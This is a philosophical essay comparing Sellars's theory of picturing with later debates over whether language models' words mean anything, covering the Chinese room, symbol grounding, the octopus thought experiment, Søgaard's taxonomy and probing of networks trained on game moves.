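Sellars wrote the paper for the American Catholic Philosophical Association about Thomas Aquinas's doctrine that a mind in the act of knowing a thing has the same form as the thing. Someone who thinks about a triangle has its form in her mind, although nothing in her head becomes triangular. *The Identity of Knower and Known* (O'Callaghan 2014) examines how Sellars restated this doctrine using "isomorphism", a term from set theory for sameness of structure. Sellars thought that a mind and the world share a structure in the order of nature, as the robot's tape and its surroundings do. He called this relation picturing and distinguished it from meaning and truth.

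Sellars used the word "signifying" for meaning. He held that "The German word 'rot' signifies red" classifies the word "rot", although it seems to report a relation between the word and a colour. The sentence tells an English speaker that "rot" has the same role in German as "red" has in English. Similarly, a person who explains that a piece of ivory is a bishop is telling us how players may move it, and isn't relating the ivory to a clergyman. Sellars later introduced a notation in which •red• applies to any word, in any language, that has the role of the English word "red". "'Rot' means red" then becomes "'Rot's are •red•s".

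He treated "refers to" and "is about" in the same way, so on his view none of these phrases names a relation between speakers and their surroundings. Koons and Sachs trace this departure from the usual idea of reference to his nominalism, the view that only particular things exist. If "red" got its meaning by being related to something, that thing would most obviously be redness, an abstract entity of the kind Sellars wanted to avoid.

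A person could classify the robot's patterns too. If a row of dots on the tape has roughly the role in the robot's workings that "lightning" has in English, we can say that the dots signify lightning. Sellars thought that translating between "robotese" and English in this way presupposes that the robot's patterns picture its environment. Picturing and signifying are still different, because picturing relates the patterns to the storm, while signifying relates the robot's "words" to ours.

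### Two letters in place of three statements

In "Truth and 'Correspondence'" (1962), Sellars extended the theory of picturing to human language. He used the term "natural-linguistic objects" for written and spoken tokens considered as things in nature, with causes and effects. A biologist who knew no English could in principle study them by recording which noises people make near which things and what they do next. Picturing is a relation between natural-linguistic objects and the objects they map.

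Predicates make this harder to see. "The kettle is hot" appears to have two significant parts, one for the kettle and one for hotness. If every part of a picture must correspond to an object, hotness seems to have to be an object too. Sellars replied that a language could do without predicates. His example has three statements, "fa", "aRb" and "gb". Suppose "a" names a kettle and "b" a cup, while "f" means "is hot", "g" means "is blue" and "R" means "is heavier than". We can drop "f", "g" and "R" and express the same things through the style and position of the two names.

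| Statement | With predicates | Without predicates |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle is hot | fa | The "a" is bold |
| The kettle is heavier than the cup | aRb | The "a" is to the left of the "b" |
| The cup is blue | gb | The "b" is italic |

All three statements together come out as

**a** *b*

The original version used seven letters. The new one uses two, one for each object, and none of its parts stands for heat, weight or colour. A map works the same way. Koons and Sachs describe Sellars's example of a circle that represents Urbana, Illinois. The circle's size gives the city's population, and its position relative to another circle gives the distance and direction to Chicago.

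Sellars concluded that predicates do the same job in ordinary notation. Putting "f" beside "a" gives the "a" a certain look, as printing it in bold does, and like boldness, the "f" doesn't name anything. So in "fa" the name "a" pictures the kettle, and pictures it as hot by having an "f" next to it.

This changes Wittgenstein's theory, in which a picture is a fact that represents another possible fact. Sellars objected that talk of facts is talk about true statements, since "it is a fact that the kettle is hot" amounts to "'The kettle is hot' is true". A relation between facts would therefore bring truth into the account from the start. Sellars wanted a relation that holds whether or not anyone evaluates a statement, so on his view objects picture objects. We can describe a bold letter, a hot kettle, and how the one comes to accompany the other without using the word "fact". This is enough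 to answer the objection that the bold "a" pictures a hot kettle only because of the fact that it is bold.

Only atomic statements picture, meaning the simplest statements about particular things, such as "the kettle is hot", without words like "not", "or", "if" and "all". A picture of a cup contains nothing that corresponds to "not", and a picture of a cup that is either blue or green would have to show it as one or the other. For Sellars, more complex statements guide how pictures are made. "The cup is not blue" rules out any picture in which the cup is blue. The robot uses its general sentence about thunder to determine what to add to the tape after a flash, but that sentence pictures neither the flash nor the thunder.

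In *Science and Metaphysics* (1968), Sellars explained truth as correct assertibility under the rules of a language, which applies to arithmetic and ethics as well as to statements about everyday objects. "Seven is prime" can be true in this sense without picturing anything. He used picturing to explain the correctness of only the simplest factual statements.

### How training produces a map

No one drew up a wiring diagram for human speakers, so their habits must have another source. In an earlier paper, "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars distinguished three kinds of transition that people make with language, each with a counterpart in the robot.

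In a language-entry transition, something non-linguistic leads to a token, as when a person sees a ripe tomato and says "this is red". The robot makes such a transition when an echo causes it to print a sentence. In an intra-linguistic transition, one token leads to another, as when someone thinks "there was lightning" and then "there will be thunder". In a language-departure transition, a token leads to action, as when a person thinks "I shall now raise my hand" and her hand goes up. Similarly, the robot prints that it will do A and then does A.

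People learn these transitions under norms. A child who calls a green apple red gets corrected, under the rule that people should respond with "red" only to red things. But if she had to know and obey that rule to learn the word, she would already need a language in which to understand it, and rules for that language too. Sellars avoided this regress by distinguishing what ought to be from what someone ought to do. "Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour" sets a standard for clocks, which do not follow rules, and implies that the people who look after them ought to make sure they strike on time. Similarly, the rule for "red" initially sets a standard for the child's responses, and her parents ought to help her meet it by rewarding some responses and discouraging others. She can respond correctly before she understands any rule, and later she can state the rule and teach it to someone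 else.

Norms have effects in nature because people who accept a rule come to behave in regular ways. Sellars took this as an axiom: "espousal of principles is reflected in uniformities of performance". A researcher can describe these regularities without using words like "correct". She can record that English speakers in good light say "red" near red things, that certain sentences lead them to others, and that they say "I shall now" before making certain movements. Picturing consists in such regularities, which connect tokens with each other and with things.

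The resulting picture needn't look like its subject. Koons and Sachs stress that it covers time as well as space, because a person can use "strike the match, and it will light" only by mapping one event after another. By 1968 Sellars was also describing the isomorphism as a relation between two sets of relations. The relations among the tokens must match those among the things, so it isn't enough for each token to have its own cause.

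### What makes a picture correct

Sellars himself raised an objection to this account in *Naturalism and Ontology* (1979). Natural relations such as causation and resemblance hold or fail to hold, but they are not correct or incorrect. Calling a sentence a correct picture applies a norm, so picturing seems not to be a purely natural relation. He replied that "correct" is a normative word, but that the rules of correctness speakers accept produce factual uniformities, and these uniformities make up the relation of picturing.

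*Science and Metaphysics* shows how this allows for mistakes. A simple factual statement is correct if it matches the picture that the world and the language would together generate under the uniformities that the rules maintain. Suppose a man in a dim hallway takes a navy coat for black and says "that coat is black". English speakers' training would lead them to call the coat "navy" in daylight. His token differs from the one that this training would generate, so it pictures the coat incorrectly. The general pattern of responses, rather than his response on this occasion, determines whether the token is correct.

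The philosopher Jay Rosenberg, an early defender of picturing who gave it up for much of his career and later returned to it, thought that nobody can step outside language to check whether the whole pattern fits the world. On his view, to learn whether "a is red" is a correct picture, "the only thing that we need to find out is whether a is red". This can make the idea of picturing seem unnecessary, since we check a picture by ordinary observation.

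Koons and Sachs answer that a bad picture has consequences whether or not anyone can inspect it from outside. They imagine Isabella, whose map places Chicago south of Urbana. She drives south and doesn't reach Chicago. Or she believes that dipping a match in water will light it, dips one, and nothing happens. Her perceptions then conflict with what she expected, which gives her a practical reason to revise her map. The mismatch between her map and the world explains why she has reason to revise it, even though she learns of the mismatch only through further perceptions and thoughts.

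This seems right about Isabella, but actions can succeed without accuracy. An animal that flees at every rustle may survive longer than one that flees only from predators, although most of its alarms are false. Pressure from failed actions would then preserve an inaccurate map, because false alarms do little harm and missed predators do a great deal. Koons and Sachs claim that practical pressure consistently favours accuracy. It would be safer to say that it does so where errors in either direction have serious consequences, as they do for someone trying to drive to Chicago.

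Sellars also wanted to allow that one whole language could picture the world better than another. A physicist's vocabulary may map a kettle of boiling water more adequately than a cook's, and he thought that science moves towards better pictures over time. Peirce had similarly linked truth to the end of inquiry, and Legg describes him as declining to define truth as correspondence between words and world. Sellars complained that, without picturing, Peirce had no fixed point outside people's beliefs by which to say what inquiry was approaching.

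### Is picturing a kind of meaning?

Sellars's readers disagree about whether picturing has anything to do with meaning. The philosopher Huw Price distinguishes two notions of representation. A fuel gauge or a barometer has e-representation because its state varies with the environment. A statement has i-representation because of its role in a network of inferences and other uses. Price classes Sellars's picturing as e-representation and would rather keep the word "true" for i-representation. On this view, we can learn something about an organism's relation to its environment by describing how tokens vary with their surroundings, but this doesn't settle what the tokens mean.

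Luz Christopher Seiberth, in *Intentionality in Sellars* (2022), agrees that picturing isn't a semantic relation, but on his reading it gives referring words their sense and supports the norms that make up empirical truth. He and Price would differ over a set of tokens that has all the right inferential connections but no regular connection with things. Price can say that it lacks one of two independent kinds of representation, but if Seiberth is right, its names would not be about anything in the world. Sellars's text favours Seiberth here, since "Being and Being Known" calls the isomorphism "a necessary condition" of the intellect's signifying the real order.

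The philosopher John McDowell thinks Sellars had no need for picturing. Sellars supposed that if meaning were a relation to the world, it would require entities such as redness. McDowell points to theories of truth in the style of the logician Alfred Tarski. Such a theory can include the clauses that "a" refers to the kettle and that "f" is true of something just when it is hot, which together imply that "fa" is true just when the kettle is hot. These clauses relate words to a kettle and to hot things without mentioning hotness. McDowell concludes that a blind spot kept Sellars from seeing that meaning itself can connect language with the world.

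McDowell is right that the clauses relate words to things, but they don't explain why "a" refers to the kettle and not the cup. Donald Davidson, who made such theories central to the study of meaning, acknowledged that a list of what each name refers to does not analyse reference. In Kaplan's terms, the list states the semantic facts but not what makes them so, which picturing was supposed to help explain. More fundamentally, McDowell rejects the idea that this needs a separate explanation below the level of concepts. He shares Sellars's fear that thought might lose contact with the world, a condition he called "frictionless spinning in a void", but he thinks perception already puts thinkers in touch with things, because what a person sees is itself something she can think.

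Robert Brandom, who taught at the University of Pittsburgh as Sellars had, rejects picturing for a different reason. In *On the Way to a Pragmatist Theory of the Categories*, Brandom (2026) recalls Richard Rorty's suggestion that Sellars's admirers fall into two schools, depending on which of two passages they value most. In one, Sellars writes that in describing and explaining, "science is the measure of all things". In the other, he writes that to call someone's state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Rorty and Brandom built on the second. Brandom explains words such as "of" and "about" by what speakers do with them when they keep track of one another's claims. If Ann says that the man in the corner is a spy, and you know that he is the new postman, you can report that Ann claims of the postman that he is a spy. Other people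 can then use her claim in their own reasoning, and Brandom thinks we need no further relation of picturing to explain how the claim is about the postman.

Sachs (2018), in *‘We pragmatists mourn Sellars as a Lost Leader’*, traces Rorty's break with Sellars to his criticism of Rosenberg's early defence of picturing. Sachs treats the contrast between picturing and signifying as a pragmatist distinction, so he sees less reason for the break than Rorty did. O’Shea likewise argues that Sellars combined the pragmatist and realist sides of his thought more thoroughly than most readers realise. He brings together Brandom's account of norms and the work of Ruth Millikan, who defended picturing against Rorty and Brandom and explained it in terms of biological function.

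### Animals, persons and feedback

Picturing is most useful where Brandom's approach has trouble, with creatures that don't talk. A rabbit has no commitments that other rabbits could challenge, but it seems to know where its burrow is. Koons and Sachs interpret picturing as the beginning of a theory of how such animals guide themselves. They trace it partly to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who ran rats through mazes and concluded that they use "cognitive maps", internal models of where an animal is relative to its goal. Sellars was citing Tolman's maps by 1949, eleven years before he first wrote about picturing.

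Iron responds regularly to water by rusting, and a thermometer responds regularly to heat, but a regular response alone is not a representation. Koons and Sachs follow Sellars in requiring that a state also lead to other states and to behaviour. Sellars called the simplest connections between states "Humean inferences", after David Hume's associations of ideas. For example, an animal that senses smoke comes to expect fire without any general thought about smoke. Suppose a hungry animal recognises a landmark, heads for a certain bush, looks for berries there and eats them. According to Koons and Sachs, its internal state represents the landmark as a place from which berries are within reach, because of the part the state plays in this sequence.

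Sellars said that maps contain no words for actions, so it is puzzling how they can guide anyone. A map may show that Chicago is north-east of Urbana, but it contains no instruction to turn right. Koons and Sachs argue that no extra instruction is needed. A person who sees a hippopotamus charging at her can run without relying on the premise "if a hippopotamus charges, I shall run", because her concern for her life already affects what she notices. They hold that prairie dogs do something similar when an alarm call sends them underground. The representation contains only a description, but it can guide action because the animal that has it wants to stay alive. Koons and Sachs acknowledge that this extends Sellars's theory, since he thought that practical reasoning did rely on a general premise of this kind.

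People picture in this way too, but they can also talk about their own inferences. A bird that eats a bad-tasting butterfly learns to avoid that kind, but other birds will not reproach it for a mistake. If someone reasons "it's a fish, so it's a mammal," other people will tell her that this doesn't follow, and she has to defend the step or give it up. The psychological process may be the same association as before, but she is now answerable for it.

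In *A cybernetic theory of persons*, Sachs uses feedback to explain the difference between picturing and signifying. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had studied machines that act, register the result and adjust their next action. Sachs interprets picturing as cycles of such behaviour, and signifying as the coordination of these cycles between several agents. A single robot that corrects its steering would therefore picture without signifying.

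One complaint about picturing is that it adds nothing to the roles that words have in inference. Koons and Sachs reply that inferential role gives a thought its content, while regular variation with the environment makes that content empirical. A rule book for an invented game could connect its terms tightly without describing anything outside the game. This reply shows that thought about the world needs some regular connection with the world, but Brandom can accept such a connection as a cause of what people say without calling it a picture. The case for picturing is stronger for the rabbit, because there the connection has to explain how the animal finds a burrow it can't currently see. The fact that burrows cause states in rabbits doesn't explain this by itself. It also matters that the relations between those states match the relations between burrow, bush and landmark.

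### Whether the structure is cheap

Sellars's theory avoids the simplest form of Newman's objection because it doesn't let just any relation count as picturing. Whether the tape pictures the room depends on what causes the marks and what the marks cause, so the claim that it does could easily be false. If a technician disconnected the receiver and a random generator happened to print the same marks, the tape would match the room as well as before but would not picture it.

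The theory also deals with permutations like Putnam's. Suppose someone proposes that "a" maps the cup and "b" the kettle, with the relations adjusted to suit. The kettle still leads speakers to produce "a", and speakers who say "I shall now pick up a" then pick up the kettle. The rival mapping matches the pattern of sentences but not these causal connections between tokens and things. Sellars doesn't need speakers to have a theory of the connections, for the reason Lewis gave against Putnam.

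It is harder to say which link in the causal chain the robot's tape pictures. A triangular object shapes the echo, the echo produces a pattern of voltages in the receiver, and the voltages cause the mark. The structure of the marks matches that of the objects, but also that of the echoes and the voltages. The robot's later behavior helps, because it steers around the object and not around a voltage. But its movements alone would also fit the description of a machine that moves to keep its echoes weak.

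Mistakes raise a further problem. Suppose the robot prints "triangular object" for triangles and also for distant cones, which look triangular from the side. We want to say that it is wrong about the cones, but its actual habit connects the sentence with both, so by that standard the sentence is never wrong. In the case of the navy coat, a community's training set a standard that one speaker could fail to meet, but nobody trains or corrects the robot. Its wiring cancels a generalisation that conflicts with later sentences, but this only removes inconsistencies within the tape, and a robot could consistently mislabel every distant cone.

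The standard could come from the designers, who meant the sentence for triangles, but then the robot's errors would depend on their intentions. Or it could come from a history in which the habit was useful because of triangles, which is Millikan's approach. Sellars doesn't say which applies to the robot. His account therefore explains how the tape corresponds to the room better than it explains how the tape could be wrong about it.

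### Who does the picturing

On Sellars's theory, tokens do the picturing. The patterns on the tape picture the robot's surroundings, and noises, ink marks and brain states picture ours. They do this as objects in nature related to other objects, and no one has to interpret them. The robot's tape would go on picturing the room if every person vanished, as long as the robot kept running.

But tokens can't picture alone, because the system that uses them supplies the method of projection through its habits of producing tokens, moving from one to another, and acting on them. In the robot these habits come from wiring, and in a rabbit from learning and inherited tendencies. In human beings they also come from other people, who train the young and correct each other, so a speaker who misuses a word is wrong by a standard that the whole community maintains. Users give a token its place in the picture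 by responding to things in regular ways, not by thinking about its object, and they usually don't think about the token either. Signifying, by contrast, belongs to users who can compare the roles of words. A solitary robot's marks could map a thunderstorm, but only someone with a language could say that one of them means lightning.

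## A room that answers in Chinese, and an octopus on a telegraph cable

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself inside a machine, whereas Sellars's robot has nobody inside reading its tape. His target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the right answer is no, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give such answers because it contained general information about restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story, a view Searle called "strong AI".

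Searle asks us to suppose that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look like squiggles to him. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese characters, along with rules in English for which characters to hand back in response to which others. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. With practice and good enough rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. To someone outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones.

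### Searle's three premises

Searle's argument runs as follows.

1. Programs are formal. A program specifies what to do with symbols according to their shapes, whatever they stand for.
2. Minds have content. A belief that it is raining is the belief it is because of what would make it true, and people can express it in sentences of many different shapes.
3. Form does not suffice for content. Someone can carry out every step of a program without understanding what its symbols are about.

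Searle concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, to give something a mind. He still thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that an artificial machine could too if it had the relevant causal powers of a brain. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

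On Searle's view, a computer's symbols have only derived content. If you type "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it prints "4", but he argues that the "4" means nothing to the computer. The people who program the machine, type the questions and read the answers use the symbols to stand for numbers, and he locates all of the computer's apparent intentionality in their minds. He says they could also interpret what goes into and comes out of his stomach as information.

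The room supports only part of this. It shows that handling the characters doesn't give the man any thoughts about hamburgers. But the slips he passes out have Chinese words on them, and if a language community can be the user, those words are about hamburgers whatever any particular programmer or reader has in mind.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

Researchers at Berkeley objected that the man is only one component of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the characters and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

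This answer assumes that a person understands whatever a system inside him understands. But not every ability transfers in this way, since your immune system can tell one virus from another and you can't. Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language, and replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the characters, and Searle's critics were talking about something else in the man's head. Searle has a better point when he asks what reason there is to believe in this second understander. The only evidence is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. So neither the man's ignorance nor the quality of the answers settles whether the system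 understands anything.

The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. He pointed out that the reply is no longer consistent with the claim that thinking is only symbol manipulation, since it adds causal relations with the world. He then imagined himself in the robot's head. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He concluded that the robot has no intentional states.

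Searle assumes here that causal connections could give the characters content only if the person handling them knew about the connections. Sellars would have rejected this, since nobody inside his robot has to know what its tape pictures. Searle is right that adding a camera wouldn't teach the man Chinese. But if a hamburger in front of the camera regularly produces a certain character, and that character leads the robot to reach for the hamburger, the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the character represents hamburgers.

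### A dictionary with no way out

Stevan Harnad asked that separate question in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every string of characters they look up leads only to more characters. If they already speak another language, the task is hard but perhaps possible. People who decipher ancient languages do something similar, relying on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks that learning a first language from the dictionary alone would be impossible, and that a program with nothing but symbols is in much the same position.

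Harnad presented Searle's room as another example of his own problem, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the two asked different questions. Searle asked whether anyone understands, and Harnad asked whether the symbols are connected to things without an interpreter's help. The answers can differ. A sorting machine, for example, might label apples "ripe" because of their colour and send them down the right chute. Its labels are connected to ripe apples, but few people would say the machine understands ripeness. Searle also thought his argument applied to every program, even one that simulates each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Harnad was concerned only with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought combining them with neural networks could solve the problem.

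In his proposal, a network learns from examples and feedback which features of retinal images distinguish horses from anything that might be mistaken for them. The system attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features, and learns "stripes" in the same way. It can then define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could use this definition to recognise one, because "zebra" inherits its connection to the world from the simpler words. So a dictionary can supply most of a vocabulary, as long as some of the words are already connected to things.

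Harnad warned against treating this as simply plugging a camera into a finished symbol system. He thought that picking out horses among similar-looking things was a large part of what cognition has to do. He also conceded that a system could pass every test of naming and describing things and still lack subjective meaning, which would leave Searle's question open even if Harnad's were answered.

### The octopus

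People wrote the rules for the programs that Searle and Harnad discussed. A language model learns its parameters from text, so perhaps it could learn meanings from text too. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU is natural language understanding), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that it can't.

They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation M between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey:

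M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains pairs (e, i). For example, M pairs "Open the window!" with a speaker's aim of getting a listener to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning in a language, which stays the same across occasions. Listeners use conventional meaning to help work out the speaker's intent. If a friend tells you that a photographer asked her "to do a Napoleon", you start from the emperor's name and work out that she means posing with a hand inside her coat.

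In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. Over time O learns to predict how B will reply to A, and notices that some words occur in similar contexts. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

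O handles small talk well, because A and B mostly exchanged notes about their days to pass the evenings, and replies of that sort need only fit what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. O has never come across a coconut or a rope and can't try out the design. But B used to answer "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about similar-sounding things, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, because she assumes that B wrote the message, interprets it by the conventions of English and supplies an intention behind it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. O can't connect her words with sticks or bears, so it can't help. Bender and Koller remark that A would discover the deception at this point if she survived the bear.

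Bender and Koller use the story to argue that a learner with access only to form cannot learn M or C, however long it listens, because form alone doesn't contain enough information about what lies outside language. They allow that such a learner can pick up grammar, similarities between words and other useful reflections of meaning. But they predict that its replies will sooner or later reveal what it hasn't learned, since people keep having new things to say. They tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

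The prediction now looks weaker than the claim about learning. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, though they aren't a clean test, because developers also train them on human judgements and often on images. But the example was a poor one anyway. Someone who had read a lot about levers and rope but had never seen a coconut could still suggest a longer arm for the catapult. Useful advice often depends on how words are related to one another, and text contains plenty of information about that. This wouldn't refute the claim about learning, because a learner could give good advice about coconuts without being able to pick one out from a row of fruit.

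Bender and Koller isolate the claim better in two other examples. In one, a model trains on the text of many Java programs, without seeing what they do when they run, and then has to execute one. In the other, a model trains on a lot of English text and many photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. They admit that the tasks are unfair, and say this is because the training data lack the connection that constitutes meaning.

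Colleagues objected that published code often includes tests that specify what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that these tests give partial access to meaning, at least to a learner that someone has equipped to recognise and interpret them. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe a formal study by Merrill and colleagues that makes this more precise. Assertions in the text allow a learner to emulate meaning in some very regular languages. But this may be impossible for any computation when the same expression can have different values in different contexts, as "here" and "she" do in English.

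"Cool idea, great job!" keeps its meaning in English even though the octopus who sends it hasn't learned what English expressions conventionally mean. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further than the octopus argument. They claim that a model's words have no literal meaning, because the model lacks the necessary intentions.

### Meaning without reference

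Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that this kind of argument ties meaning too closely to reference. As Xie and Alanwar summarise their view, a state inside a system gets its meaning from its relations with the system's other states, so learning from text alone can give a model a significant part of meaning. Philosophers call this conceptual-role semantics. The role of "uncle" includes its connections with "brother", "parent" and "niece". Someone who knows these connections can infer from "Tom is Mary's uncle" that Mary is Tom's niece, without ever having met an uncle. The view can also account for words such as "phlogiston", which have meaning although they refer to nothing.

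On this account O could learn part of what "rope" means by learning that people tie it, cut it and hang things from it. Bender and Koller would call that a reflection of meaning, so this part of the disagreement is about the word "meaning". An unsigned essay, *Language Models and Meaning*, raises a different objection. "A scalpel is a surgical instrument" is true because of what "scalpel" means, while "a scalpel is sharp" is a fact about scalpels. According to the essay, a model trained on text treats both as likely sentences and cannot distinguish the two kinds of truth. The essay offers no experiment to support this. Quine doubted that anyone could make this distinction, so the objection may be a problem for any theory of conceptual role, whether it is about machines or people.

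A harder test is whether role could distinguish between two worlds with the same structure. Suppose that a distant planet is an exact mirror image of Earth. Its inhabitants speak a language that sounds like English, but their "left" means the side we call right. They write "the heart is on the left", as we do, and they are correct, because their hearts are on that side. Leaving aside a few particle physics experiments that can distinguish left from right, every text written here has a counterpart there. Their printed letters are reversed, but once someone types both texts into computers, the files contain the same sequence of tokens.

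Two identical models trained in the same way, one on each planet's text, would end up with the same parameters. "Left" would have the same role in both, yet it stands for opposite sides on the two planets. This difference affects whether a sentence is true. If a visitor from the other planet looked at you and said "your heart is on the left", her sentence would be false in her own language.

Piantadosi and Hill can accept this result, since they never claimed that role settles reference. But if a sentence's content is what would make it true, role supplies only part of that content, though perhaps a large part. The same trick wouldn't work with "up" and "down", because things fall down and the text would include that fact. Most words have so many connections that few alternatives would fit them all, provided that we exclude the arbitrary relations behind Newman's objection. "Left" refers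 to one side rather than the other because people here taught each other the word while pointing to that side, and these people wrote the text. Studying the text's structure would not reveal this fact about its origin.

### Five positions and a sixth

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard, in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), sorted the debate by two kinds of meaning. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, such as the step from "she bought a car" to "she bought a vehicle", while referential semantics concerns relations between text and the world. He also asked where any reference comes from, and whether it belongs to all language models or only to chatbots that learn from human feedback. These choices allow sixteen combinations, and he found defenders for five of them.

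- Language models have neither kind. He places Searle and Bender and Koller here.
- They have inferential semantics only. Piantadosi and Hill hold this view, as William Rapaport had held it about earlier language programs.
- They have both kinds, and their words refer because the structure of their internal states resembles that of the world. Søgaard defended this view himself in 2022 and 2023.
- They have both kinds, and their words refer because the models belong to chains of communication that lead back to things. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen take this line.
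- They have inferential semantics, but only chatbots trained on human feedback also have reference. Patrick Butlin and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold versions of this view.

Søgaard thinks that people who deny models any semantics should, and probably do, mean only that models lack reference. Models are too small to memorise all their training text, so they have to generalise, and they draw inferences about new sentences. He also treats the claim that form cannot yield meaning as an empirical one that might turn out to be false. Searle could accept that models generalise and draw inferences, and still deny that the inferences involve any understanding.

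To support his claim about reference, Søgaard relies on experiments in which researchers matched representations from separate systems. They extracted bilingual dictionaries without any example translations, because words occupy similar positions relative to one another in models of different languages. They also matched text models with image models, using very little information about which words go with which images. These results give some reason to doubt the conclusion Bender and Koller draw from their example of the unlabelled photographs. Søgaard calls the result "weak" referential semantics, because it relates a model's states to other representations of the world rather than to the world itself. Bender and Koller had already considered machine translation of this sort, and said that if it became accurate enough, it would show that translation doesn't require understanding.

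Søgaard believes his view escapes Newman's objection because the distance between two states of a model is a fixed quantity, measured by the angle between their vectors, and because he requires the relations among states to be ones that people can interpret. Fixing the distances does rule out arbitrary relations among the model's states, but it doesn't help with the mirror planet, since reflection preserves every distance. And if a relation counts only when people can interpret it, the account depends on people, though it was supposed to find reference inside the model.

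Søgaard uses a thought experiment to argue against reserving reference for chatbots. A developer trains a model further on conversations, but the model is already so good that none of its parameters change. The resulting chatbot is identical to the original model, yet its words would refer and the original's would not. If people then copied both, the internet would fill with identical files, only some of which have reference. Søgaard finds this absurd, but it is less absurd if reference depends on history. A perfect forgery can match a genuine banknote in every detail and still be a forgery. Similarly, the two planets' models are identical although their "left" stands for different sides. Søgaard's own final position lets history contribute to reference, so it should also allow identical models to differ in reference.

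He makes a stronger case against relying on history alone. If a causal connection with text were enough, a model would qualify even if it had learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops. Two models might also both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates "slams" with "door" and the other because it associates "Benny" with "door". Both trained on the same text, but the first seems closer to what the sentence means. The difference lies in what they learned, which also depends on the random numbers their training started from.

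Søgaard therefore proposes a sixth combination, in which all language models have both kinds of semantics, and internal structure and external history both contribute to reference. He suggests that structure matters more for colour words and communicative chains matter more for proper names. This fits the examples so far, since the relations among "red", "orange" and "yellow" help a good deal to identify which colours they are, but the role of "Felix Green" may not distinguish him from another man with that surname.

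### Adding cameras and instruments

Many current models train on images as well as text, and some receive readings from instruments or use other tools. This affects the three stories differently.

All of Searle's premises still apply to a program that processes pictures. The picture reaches the program as numbers, so the program is as formal as one that processes words, and a man in a room could do the same arithmetic without knowing that the numbers came from a picture. But the premises concern what a program can do by itself. To deny content to the program together with its camera, Searle needs the further assumption behind his answer to the robot reply, that the causal links contribute no content unless someone inside knows about them.

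Harnad's dictionary analogy no longer applies to a model that learns from captioned photographs, because the model can connect words with images as well as with other words. A thermometer reading is a less clear case. The warmth of the room causes the model to receive "21", but the model receives it as another symbol, as it would in a weather report. On Harnad's account, the model would also need to be able to pick out warm things by how they affect its sensors.

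Bender and Koller say that their argument doesn't cover such models. Its main premise is that training includes only form, and they accept that a model could learn meaning from captions or records of successful conversations, to the extent that these reveal what people meant. Their point about listeners still applies, since A could read meaning into a reply from a machine with a camera as readily as into one from O.

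Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Xie and Alanwar report that models trained on pictures and text often answer questions about a picture without using it. They also tested programs that control robots. One program, which had a camera and a motorised arm, completed the right task in 97 per cent of trials when only the instruction showed which task to do. In other scenes, where the layout of the objects was enough to identify the task, changing the instruction made no difference to what the program did, and it never carried out the new one.

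## A network trained on board-game moves, and one trained on taxi routes

The octopus on the telegraph cable replied well without ever having seen a rope, and people dispute what its messages mean. A neural network also has activations, internal numbers that its users don't read. Even if a chatbot's words get all their reference from English speakers, these numbers might map something by themselves, as the tape in Sellars's robot maps a room. Since 2022, researchers have looked for such maps in small networks trained on lists of moves. Unlike with ordinary language, they know exactly what a correct map of a board game or a street plan would contain.

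### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Suppose a network has processed the first twenty moves of a board game, and we want to know whether its activations record what is on square E6. We collect activations from thousands of games, label each set with what was on E6 at that moment, train the probe on most of these pairs, and test it on the rest. Training the probe doesn't change the network. A linear probe scores each possible answer using a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of processing, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

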